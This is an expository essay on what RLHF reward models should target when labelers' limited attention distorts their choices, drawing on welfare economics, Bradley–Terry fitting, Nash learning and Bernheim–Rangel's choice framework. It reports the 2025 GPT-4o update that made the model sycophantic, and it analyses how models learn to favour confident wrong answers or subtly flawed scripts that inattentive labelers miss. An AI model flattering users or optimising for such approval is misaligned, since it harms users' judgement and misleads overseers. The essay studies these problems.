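# What a reward model should target when human choices are distorted by limited attention

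## How reward models learn from choices, and how limited attention changes those choices

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers train it on human judgements, most often records of which of two outputs a person picked, and then train the other system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was the central step in turning text predictors into chat assistants around the time of ChatGPT's release, and developers still use it alongside newer methods.

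Labelers, the people who choose between replies, have limited time and miss things. A labeler who does not notice a false claim in a reply may well pick that reply, and a reward model trained on her choice will tend to score similar replies highly. Her choice then differs from the one she would have made on a closer reading, and perhaps from what would serve the person who asked the question. Which of these three should the score track? Welfare economists, who rank outcomes by how well off they leave people, have long argued over a closely related question, because they too have to judge what is good for people largely from what people choose.

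### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the early standard recipe, which comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. Labelers then compare replies to about 33,000 prompts, and the developers train a reward model on these comparisons. In the last stage, the language model writes replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. No human judges the replies in this stage, so whatever the labelers missed earlier affects training through the scores. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting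 point, because hard optimization of an imperfect score tends to produce replies that score well for bad reasons.

Training recipes have grown longer since then. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran most of the reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, then added preference reward models at the end for general requests. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert remarks that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. Developers collect these preferences in different ways. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two replies side by side, and other products have only a thumbs-up button. For training, most developers reduce graded comparisons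 to pairs, with one reply marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

To get from pairs to scores they usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model every output has a reward r, and the probability that a person chooses output A over output B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

The formula is easier to read in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 88% about 2; probabilities below one half have negative log-odds. In these units the Bradley–Terry model is a subtraction:

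log-odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B).

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between rewards. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each labeled pair, training lowers the loss −log P(chosen over rejected). If the chosen reply's reward is 2 higher than the rejected reply's, this loss is about 0.13; if it is 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the parameters change much more. When many people label the same pair, the average loss is lowest where the predicted share choosing each reply equals the observed share. If 55% of labelers pick A, for example, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In practice a pair often gets only one label,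 so the reward model has to pool evidence across similar pairs, but the gap is still near zero for an even vote and grows as the vote becomes more lopsided.

That last step assumes that people split evenly only when two outputs are about equally good.

### Overlooking an option, overlooking a fact

The classical theory of revealed preference in economics makes a similar assumption, that someone who takes x when y is available likes x at least as much as y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay observed in *Revealed Attention* (2012) that this inference works only if the chooser considered y. Research in marketing and psychology shows that shoppers do not consider every brand on sale. A shopper who never looked at the bottom shelf has not ranked the cereal there below the one in her basket. The options a person considers form what economists call her consideration set.

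She can also look at an item and miss something about it, such as a delivery charge in small print. In *Behavioral Inattention*, Gabaix (2017) collected estimates of this second kind of inattention, including how much of an opaque add-on charge buyers take into account.

Labelers can overlook a whole reply or something within it. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine replies to a prompt, and a labeler ranking nine may barely look at the seventh. In the ordinary two-reply comparison, though, both replies are on the screen and the task is to read them, so a labeler is more likely to overlook a problem inside a reply, such as a wrong date, a missing warning, or a bug forty lines into a program.

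In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well crowdworkers notice errors. They showed crowdworkers two outputs at a time and asked one group to mark specific errors and another to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. As an occasional attention check, they replaced one output with a reply to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated that reply below the other output more than 97% of the time, so they were doing the task properly. The researchers also used hidden instructions to make the language models sound either authoritative or hesitant, and checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the reply sounded assertive and smaller when it sounded cautious. Factual errors also lowered the overall quality ratings far less than refusals to answer did, and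 refusals are easy to spot.

The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not an unbiased standard, and the models date from 2023. The explanation does not depend on the model, though, because readers have to work to check a claim but notice tone without effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data.

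### The attention-scaled channel

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to describe choices of this sort:

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ (delta) is the deliberative reward of one output minus that of the other. Deliberative reward is the value an evaluator would assign after taking in all the relevant information and applying the intended criterion. β (beta), which Xing calls the attention multiplier, is the factor by which attention scales Δ before it affects choices. β is never negative, and when it is zero, Δ has no effect. η (eta), the default term, is a push towards one output for reasons other than its value, such as its position on the screen or its format. All three can change from one comparison to the next. When η is 0 and β is 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with deliberative reward as the reward. Xing motivates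 the formula with a theory in which attention takes effort, so people ration it.

For a pair with Δ = 2 and no default, 88% of people choose the better output at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.5, 55% at β = 0.1, and 50% at β = 0. Because β cannot be negative, lowering it can move the share towards one half but cannot make most people choose the worse output.

The formula needs η to account for that. A classic experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), isolates the effect of a default. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. Because the pairs were identical, Δ was zero, and η accounts for the whole effect, a log-odds of nearly 1.4. The case of the confident wrong answer probably combines a weak β with an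 η that favors the wrong answer. If the accurate reply is better by 2, but labelers barely notice the error in the other reply (β = 0.1) and that reply's tone adds 0.5 in its favor (η = −0.5), the log-odds of choosing the accurate reply are −0.3, and only about 43% of labelers choose it.

A low β does little harm to the ranking if it is the same everywhere, because it shrinks every gap in the same proportion. Researchers in reward learning often call β a rationality parameter and set it to one value for all labelers and all pairs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each comparison its own value. There is some direct evidence that β varies between people. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people decided which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing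 knew the true gap for every pair and could estimate β for each person. The estimates ran from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold range. Comparing bars is very different from comparing chatbot replies, and the estimates reflect eyesight and effort as well as attention. But they do show that the same gap can affect one person's choices much more strongly than another's.

### Hard because close, hard because hidden

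In the earlier pair, 55% of labelers pick A. If there is no default, the log-odds are about 0.2, and many combinations of β and Δ multiply to 0.2. Two of these combinations describe very different situations.

| | Close | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in value (Δ) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Attention multiplier (β) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds of choosing A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share choosing A | 55% | 55% |
| Share choosing A if β were 1 | 55% | 88% |
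| Reward gap that a Bradley–Terry fit assigns | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the options are close and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. A close comparison might be between two thank-you notes, one slightly warmer than the other. A hidden one might be between two tidy, well-commented scripts for backing up a folder, one of which deletes the old backup before checking that the new one is complete. A labeler who reads quickly misses this flaw and chooses based on a detail of layout. Collecting more votes of the same kind would measure the 55% more precisely, but choice counts alone cannot, in general, show which situation produced it.

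The error matters once the scores are used to train another model. The usual training objective is expected reward minus λ times the drift from the starting model, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The optimal model under this objective multiplies the starting odds between two replies by exp(gap/λ). With λ = 0.5, a gap of 2 would multiply the odds of the safe script over the faulty one by about 55, but the fitted gap of 0.2 multiplies them by only 1.5. Checking the reward model against the labels would not reveal this failure, because the model predicts the votes exactly.

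Xing argues that subtle misalignment lies in hidden comparisons, and advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that bear on safety. This advice seems sound, but some even splits on such pairs will be real ties, and treating them all as hidden faults would have its own drawbacks.

### Choice, preference and welfare

So far we have assumed that the safe script in the example is better, without saying for whom or by what standard. To be more specific, we need to distinguish revealed choice, preference and welfare. A revealed choice is what a person picks, without interpretation. A preference is the comparative judgement behind the pick, made by the person's own standards. Welfare is what is good for the person, and the views below define it differently. Economists have long distinguished choice from preference, and Lambert traces one influential version of the distinction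 to a 1973 paper by Amartya Sen.

A labeler who clicks on the faulty script presumably still prefers scripts that do not lose data, so inattention has made her choice differ from her preference. Horter and colleagues base their method on the assumption that people hold true preferences, which biases can obscure in what they express. Even with perfect attention, people can prefer what is worse for their welfare. For example, a man may read two assessments of his business plan carefully and still prefer the one that flatters him to the one that would have saved his money.

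The labeler is also often a different person from the one whose welfare is at stake. When a ChatGPT user picks between two replies, he chooses for himself. A paid labeler works for a developer, from instructions, on prompts that other people may have written. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labelers pages of guidance on ranking replies as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert considers it an open question whether labels from such workplaces transfer to end users, and whether labelers follow the instructions or their own values. So even a perfectly attentive labeler might report her own taste, her guess at the user's, or her reading of the guidelines. Xing defines deliberative reward by the criterion that the party commissioning the labels intends. That is reasonable for a statistical model, but it leaves open whether the developer's criterion is a good one for the user.

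Labelers may also not always have a preference for inattention to obscure. Wu had 50 people do a standard labeling task and, on four trials each, secretly showed them the reply they had rejected when asking them to justify their choice. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of those trials. One participant picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown the other answer, and praised it as specific and accurate although it was wrong. Such participants may have read too little of either reply to notice the switch, which would make this another case of limited attention. Wu draws the more radical conclusion that labelers construct their preferences as they are asked for them.

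There are five competing views of what a reward model should target. The simplest is that it should fit the choices people actually make. A more cautious view counts only choices that do not conflict, so that one output ranks above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Some economists and reward-learning researchers would instead include inattention in the statistical model of choice and use the data to infer the underlying preference. A fourth view is that the target should be what people would choose if fully informed, whether or not their actual choices reveal it. The fifth is that there may be no settled preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any opinion, so developers should establish whether labels express preferences before deciding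 how to combine them.

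## The view that a reward model should fit the choices people make

On the simplest of the five views, a reward model should predict the choices people make. If people pick reply A over reply B 70% of the time, a good reward model predicts 70%, and there is no further fact about A and B that it could get wrong. Most developers train reward models this way, whether or not they would defend it as a principle. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a similar principle for economics.

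### The case for taking choices as they stand

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued against colleagues who wanted to use brain scans and psychological findings to test economic models and to measure how well off people are. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes their main passages in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). One of their arguments is that economic data record choices, so the content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices. If a psychologist's new theory implies something new about choices, economists can test it on choices; otherwise, they call the change to the old theory "vacuous".

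They also argued that judging people's welfare by something other than their choices is "a form of social activism", because it amounts to telling someone to change her preferences or asking someone in authority to intervene on her behalf. Standard welfare economics instead takes preferences as given and evaluates institutions.

Both arguments carry over to reward models fairly well. A developer can hold back some of the labeled pairs and count how often the reward model predicts the reply that people picked. The developer can't check a claim about what labelers would have picked on a closer reading unless someone arranges that reading. A developer who corrects the labels also has to decide which choices were mistakes. This is easy when labelers picked a reply with a script that deletes someone's backup, but much harder when the question is whether to leave a job or how to vote. A developer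 who discounts choices on such questions as inattentive may be replacing the labelers' opinions with its own.

Some people on AI safety forums offer a more modest defense. They concede that a reward model trained on biased feedback will learn biased values, but hold that this would be good enough for now. They argue that an AI that pursued what people say they prefer, biases included, would probably still avoid the worst outcomes, and people would have time to work out what they value on reflection. On this view, people's choices need not even be consistent, because supervised learning can in principle fit any rule for picking between two options, although less orderly rules are harder to learn. This defense requires much less of choices than Gul and Pesendorfer do, but it still assumes that the reward model learns the values people's choices express, biases included. Standard training sometimes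 fails to do even this, as the mathematical argument below shows.

### Objections from within economics

Noahpinion's objection to the argument about evidence comes from finance. Economists disagree about why stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some think people's tolerance for risk changes over time, and others think their expectations are mistaken. In the standard pricing equation, a price is the expected value of a product of two factors, one for preferences and one for payoffs as people expect them. Prices alone therefore cannot show which factor changed, but surveys of people's expectations might. A labeler's log-odds also contain a product, of attention and value, and it would be odd to rule out evidence other than choices about either factor on principle.

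Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers. Schipper (2009) argues in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because it has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

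Noahpinion points out that someone has to decide how to combine different people's choices into a measure of welfare. Each option, such as summing everyone's utility with equal weights or looking only at the worst-off person, is a moral opinion. A reader of the blog replied that Gul and Pesendorfer were discussing how to judge one person's welfare, which is a separate matter from combining many people's. The reader is right about their essay, but a reward model usually gives a reply one score on behalf of everyone who labeled it, so the person who trains it has picked a method of combining different people's choices, intentionally or not.

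Defenders of revealed choice can also reply that inattention may itself be a sensible choice, because reading takes effort. A shopper who does not compare every cereal may have sensibly decided that a slightly better breakfast is not worth ten minutes in the aisle, and an outsider who overrules her ignores the value of her time. This is a good reply for shoppers but a much weaker one for paid labelers, because the labeler has to do the close reading while the user is the one harmed by a missed error. A labeler can ration her attention in a way that makes sense for her and still leave the user with a faulty script.

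### When a score can reproduce the choices

Suppose labelers compare three replies to one prompt, A, B and C, in all three pairings, and write ℓ(AB) for the log-odds of choosing A over B. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards r, then

ℓ(AB) + ℓ(BC) + ℓ(CA) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Xing proves that the converse also holds, for any number of outputs, as long as the comparisons connect all the outputs and every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A reward that reproduces the log-odds exactly exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

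The proof builds the reward by giving one output a reward of 0. It scores any other output by following a chain of comparisons from that output to the first and adding up the log-odds. If two chains gave different totals, going out along one and back along the other would trace a cycle whose sum is not zero. So when every cycle sums to zero, all chains from an output to the first give the same total, and the reward is well defined up to a constant added to every score.

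If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, choices pass this test, because a constant β only rescales the rewards. Choices will generally fail it if β differs from pair to pair.

A reward can pass this test and still be a bad one. Suppose β is 0.5 everywhere, and labelers also favor a familiar format by a fixed amount in every comparison. The cycles still sum to zero, and the fitted reward is half the deliberative reward plus a bonus for format. If an accurate reply's deliberative reward is 2 higher than its rival's, but the rival gets a format bonus of 1.5, the accurate reply's fitted reward is 0.5 lower. The reward model fits these choices perfectly, and a language model trained on it learns to favor format over accuracy.

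### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model without checking the cycles, and the fit settles on a single answer either way. Xing works out what that answer is when votes are close to even. The fitted rewards are then approximately the ones that minimize

the sum over pairs of w(ij) × [ℓ(ij) − (r(i) − r(j))]²,

where w(ij) is the share of the data that compares i with j. This is a weighted least-squares projection. With three pairs, the observed log-odds are a point in three-dimensional space, and the log-odds that some reward could produce form a plane through the origin. Fitting moves the point to the nearest place on the plane, measuring distance so that frequently compared pairs count for more. The part of the data that stuck out from the plane, the cyclic component, disappears from the reward.

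Xing's example has no default and three replies, whose deliberative rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The corresponding attention multipliers are ε, ε/2 and 5ε, so labelers are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. This could happen if B and C were nearly the same text, which would make the step missing from C easy to notice side by side, while A was organized differently and was hard to compare with either.

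Every majority in this example is correct. But the log-odds around the cycle sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no reward reproduces them. To find the fit, set C's reward to 0 and call the other two x (for A) and y (for B). If the three pairs are equally common, the quantity to minimize is proportional to

(ε − x + y)² + (ε − x)² + (5ε − y)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives two equations:

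2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε.

Their solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The fitted reward ranks B first, although A is the best reply and a majority prefers A to B. The fit divides the discrepancy of 5ε equally among the three pairs, and each pair's share of 5ε/3 is more than enough to erase A's lead of ε over B.

The approximation holds for small ε, but Xing notes that the exact solution ranks A and B in the same order at ε = 0.4. The attention multipliers are then 0.4, 0.2 and 2, and the exact rewards are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

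| Pair | True gap | Log-odds | Share choosing the better reply | Share the fitted reward predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

A system that wrote several replies and returned the highest-scoring one would return B every time, even though the gap is only 0.13.

This is awkward for the view that a reward model should fit people's choices, because the failure is visible without appealing to deliberative reward. Sixty percent of people chose A over B, but the fitted reward implies that most would choose B. The modest defense from the forums also needs repair, because the model's ranking of A and B is the opposite of what most people chose, not a biased version of it.

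Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when all pairs are equally likely to appear in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. In the table, A wins 60% of the time against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, so B ranks first. B ranks above A because of its large win over C, which is large only because C's flaw is easy to see next to B. A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such a winner among the known defects of the Borda rule. It also concludes that objectives of this kind are not value-neutral, because each one implies some rule for making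 collective decisions.

That weakens the claim that a developer who fits choices adds nothing of her own. The fitted rewards also depend on which pairs she collects, even when people's choices stay the same. In Xing's example, if half of the comparisons were between A and B and a quarter were for each of the other two pairs, the small-ε formula would give A and B equal rewards. If the share for A and B were any larger, and the other two pairs still split the rest evenly, A would come first.

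The three-reply example proves that correct majorities do not guarantee a correct ranking, but it does not establish how often real reward models reverse a ranking for this reason. Many datasets have only two replies to a prompt, so no cycle can occur within a prompt. The conflict can then arise only indirectly, when the reward model uses what it learned from one prompt to score replies to another. The best available evidence on how often reversals happen concerns whole chatbots rather than individual replies.

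### Cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Xing took a public set of 57,477 such contests between 64 models and tested whether any single score per model could have generated the votes. He left out ties, which were 31% of the contests, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Connecting 32 models takes 31 pairs, and each of the other 43 closes an independent cycle.

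Cycles will fail to sum to zero by chance alone, so Xing estimated how large the cyclic component would be by chance. He fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, used it to simulate new votes for the same pairs 2,000 times, and measured the cyclic component in each simulation. It averaged 2.5% of the total (the weighted sum of squared log-odds) and was no more than 3.5% in 95% of simulations. In the real votes it was 4.2%. If the votes reflected a single score per model, a share this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred datasets (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same p-value, 0.007.

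So Xing can reject every scalar score for these data, but the best score is not far off. Using it in place of the actual vote shares loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, where a vote equally likely to go either way carries one bit. Xing's theory gives a similar loss of 0.0038 bits, which is one-eighth of the squared size of the cyclic component. Some of the measured loss is sampling noise, and his rough correction lowers it to 0.0013 bits. No single triangle of models stands out given how many he examined, so the evidence against a scalar score comes from all the triangles combined.

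The excess remains with thresholds of 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008), but the result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the p-value on the original set of pairs rose to 0.06, and when he also included pairs with few decisive votes, the result was no longer significant at all. He suggests that many uninformative labels are diluting the signal. That may be so, but a tie is the vote one would expect from someone who misses a real difference, so a test of a theory about inattention loses relevant evidence by leaving ties out.

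The more serious difficulty is that cycles can arise without any inattention, as Xing acknowledges, because the votes pool different people and different prompts. Suppose all voters read carefully, and a third of them rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, and the log-odds around the cycle sum to about 2.1. Different prompts can also produce a cycle if one model is better at code, another at poetry and a third at history. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat all of these as cases of what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Their example, which involves no inattention, is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not see information about a grant for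 low-income students, so it learns to leave the grant out, which harms the few who need it.

I think the Arena study is good evidence that a single score per model leaves out something real, but weak evidence about attention.

### Predicting pairs without a score

A defender of revealed choice can drop the score for each reply if the trouble comes from forcing choices into one. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that reads two replies together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. These probabilities don't have to fit a ranking, so the model can learn cycles in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

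Without scores there is no highest-scoring reply to aim for, so the researchers use game theory. Two language models each reply to the same prompt, and each receives the probability that people prefer its reply to the other's. The training target is a Nash equilibrium of this game, a way of answering that wins at least half the time against any competitor. In their main algorithm, the model being trained competes against a blend of itself and the model it started from.

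This solves the problem in Xing's example. A preference model would record that 60% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C, and the equilibrium is to answer with A every time. Leaving aside ties and any penalty for drifting from the starting model, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that Nash learning settles on the reply that beats each of the others by a majority, if there is one, and otherwise mixes several replies.

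Liu and colleagues also prove that a reward model can represent people's preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This condition concerns only the direction of each majority, whereas Xing's also concerns the size of the log-odds. Xing's example has no Condorcet cycle, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would agree with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit does not produce them. Liu and colleagues also show that if at least three labelers rank the replies at random, with some replies more likely to rank high than others, the probability of a Condorcet cycle somewhere among the replies approaches one very quickly as the number of replies grows. However, a cycle somewhere among a thousand replies may involve only mediocre ones.

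Mixing replies is also appealing when people disagree. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three equally common types, each with one firm preference, whose combined choices form a cycle among three replies. The equilibrium gives each reply a third of the time. A reward model would rate the three replies equally. But if one type became even slightly rarer, one reply would get the highest rating, and a system that maximized reward would give that reply to everybody.

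A reward model can rank 16 candidate replies with 16 scores, but a model that has to compare every pair needs 120 comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this quadratic growth prohibitive for the early pairwise models, and researchers have since looked for ways to represent cycles with less computation.

Munos and colleagues write that a preference model can capture any property of human preferences to the extent that the training data contain it. For limited attention, however, the main problem is that the data also contain the effects of inattention on the choices. In the earlier example, 57% of labelers pick the confident wrong answer over the accurate one. A perfect preference model predicts 57%, and Nash learning then settles on the wrong answer. In the example of the two backup scripts, 55% of labelers choose the safe one, so the language model gains 0.05 in expected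 winning probability by writing it instead of the faulty one. If labelers saw the flaw clearly and 88% chose the safe script, the gain would be 0.38. A penalty on drifting from the starting model can outweigh the smaller gain much more easily.

These are successes by the standard of revealed choice, since the preference model has matched the choices exactly. Dropping the score therefore resolves the technical objection to Bradley–Terry fitting but leaves open whether the choices were worth matching. OpenAI faced that question with one of its products in 2025.

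### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

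OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

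Before release, the company had also tested the update against the existing model with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new version's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the users' approval despite the testers' unease, a decision it later said was wrong.

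The episode does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, because the update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment. It is unclear whether the episode involved inattention in the narrow sense. Someone who presses thumbs-up on a flattering reply may have read every word and enjoyed it, but he is less likely to be considering how a month of such replies would affect his judgement.

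A defender of revealed choice could say that OpenAI looked at too few choices. OpenAI could also observe whether people still value the advice weeks later or go back to it when the stakes are high, and a reward model that predicted those choices might have caught the problem. This seems right to me but incomplete, because thumbs-ups and later choices can conflict, and then somebody has to decide which to train on. OpenAI wrote that it was ultimately the company's responsibility to interpret user feedback correctly, and it committed to blocking future releases based on its testers' judgement even when tests with users look good.

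## The view that only choices which do not conflict should count

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose taking guidance from a person's choices only where those choices agree. If someone sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other, and there is no good reason to set either choice aside, then neither option ranks above the other. The same would apply when a user's thumbs-up conflicts with their later choices.

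### Choice situations and the relation P*

In their framework, a choice situation has two parts, a set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may change what a person picks but that an outsider judging her welfare treats as irrelevant. Their examples include when she chooses, how the options are presented, and which option is the default. For a labeler, the options might be two replies, and the ancillary condition might be a thirty-second limit with the longer reply on the left. Analysts can disagree about what counts as ancillary, but the rest of the method works the same way whatever they decide.

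The analyst also picks a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choice situations from which to take guidance, and may leave out situations in which the person misread her options. Within that domain, Bernheim and Rangel define the unambiguous choice relation, written P*:

x P* y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is also available.

If she picks y even once when she could have had x, P* does not rank x above y. If her choices are fully consistent, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

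An option is a weak welfare optimum in a set if no other option in the set ranks above it by P*. It is a strict optimum if no other option in the set even weakly improves on it. An option y weakly improves on x if, whenever both are available, the person is willing to choose x only when she is also willing to choose y, and at least once she is willing to choose y but not x. The two kinds of optimum are the same when she picks a single option every time, as labelers usually do.

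If she chooses an option from a set in any situation that counts, that option is a weak optimum in that set. P* therefore never implies that an outsider could have chosen better for her.

### Welfare without a hidden utility

Many economists think choices matter because they reveal what a person really wants. Bernheim and Rangel instead define welfare by the choices themselves and treat utility functions as a convenient way to summarize and predict behavior.

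Their main reason is that a hidden utility is very hard to identify. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a man who can split a prize with a partner or keep all of it. He always splits it, because keeping it would make him feel guilty. He might still be happiest if someone else forced the whole prize on him, since he would then have it without the guilt. Asking him to choose between deciding for himself and having the prize forced on him would not reveal this, because he would be responsible for that choice too.

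Bernheim also puts the point in a formula. Suppose a person's well-being from choosing x is

f(x) − α × [virtue of the most virtuous option − virtue of x],

where the second term is guilt and α is very large. She always picks the most virtuous option, so her guilt is always zero and her well-being is just f(x). But f never affects what she picks. Two people could make identical choices all their lives while f ranked their options in opposite orders.

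There may also be no hidden utility to find. Someone who chooses by following a checklist can be perfectly consistent without having a goal behind the checklist, and a labeler applying a developer's guidelines may be doing something similar. P* still applies to her choices because it doesn't require a theory of how she made them.

Choices may not track well-being, but there are reasons to give them weight anyway. One of Bernheim's is that if nobody can get a man to choose B over A without misleading, confusing or coercing him, he is probably better off with A. Another comes from libertarian philosophers such as Robert Nozick, who regard self-determination as a right, whether or not it makes people happier. This second reason gives little support to reward models trained on paid labels. A user has some claim to have his own choices respected, but a labeler's right to run her own life does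 not extend to deciding which replies strangers receive. The first reason applies better to labelers, provided that they had a fair chance to notice what matters to those strangers.

### Why P* cannot cycle

A ranking that goes in a circle is useless for finding the best option. P* cannot go in a circle if every finite set of options appears in the domain under at least one ancillary condition and the person always chooses something.

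To prove this for three options, suppose a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and offer her all three. She can't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. So she can't choose any of them, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses something. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice. Suppose another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not. Then she must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, because otherwise P* would also rank x above y. The other criterion implies that she should have taken x, so it overrules her choice. A criterion that never overrules her can therefore contain only rankings that P* already contains. It could contain fewer, and one with no rankings would never overrule anyone, but it would leave out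 comparisons on which all her choices agree.

Their jam example, based loosely on a well-known experiment, shows what happens when no choice is overruled. A shopper who can always take nothing chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, whatever it is, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavors. One could argue that taking nothing is best for him when there are thirty, since he chose it, or that strawberry is best, since he prefers it to every alternative when the decision is simple. His choices are compatible with either judgment, so P* leaves strawberry and taking nothing unranked. Both are optimal in the large set, even though he never picks strawberry from it.

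P* is related to the Pareto criterion, a rule economists use for groups, which counts a change as an improvement if everyone gains. Suppose that every option set appears under every ancillary condition, and that under each condition the person's choices maximize some utility function. Then x P* y exactly when x has the higher utility under all the conditions. It is as if the hurried labeler and the unhurried labeler were two people and P* kept only the rankings they shared. Bernheim insists that this is only an analogy. P* is calculated from choices, so two psychological theories that predict the same choices give the same P*, even if only one of them involves several selves.

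### The trouble with pairs

The proof that P* cannot cycle requires the person to choose from all three options at once, but most preference data for reward models contain only pairs. Bernheim and Rangel give an example of what can go wrong with only pairs, though they were not writing about machine learning. A person chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}.

Across all four choices, she never chooses b when a is available, so a P* b. She never chooses c when b is available, so b P* c. Her choices between a and c conflict, because she took c from the pair and a from the three, so P* does not rank them. The best option in the full set is a, because b and c each have another option ranked above them.

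If the choice from {a, b, c} is missing, nothing conflicts with her choice of c over a, so c P* a. P* then ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. Every option ranks below another, so P* does not determine which of the three to produce.

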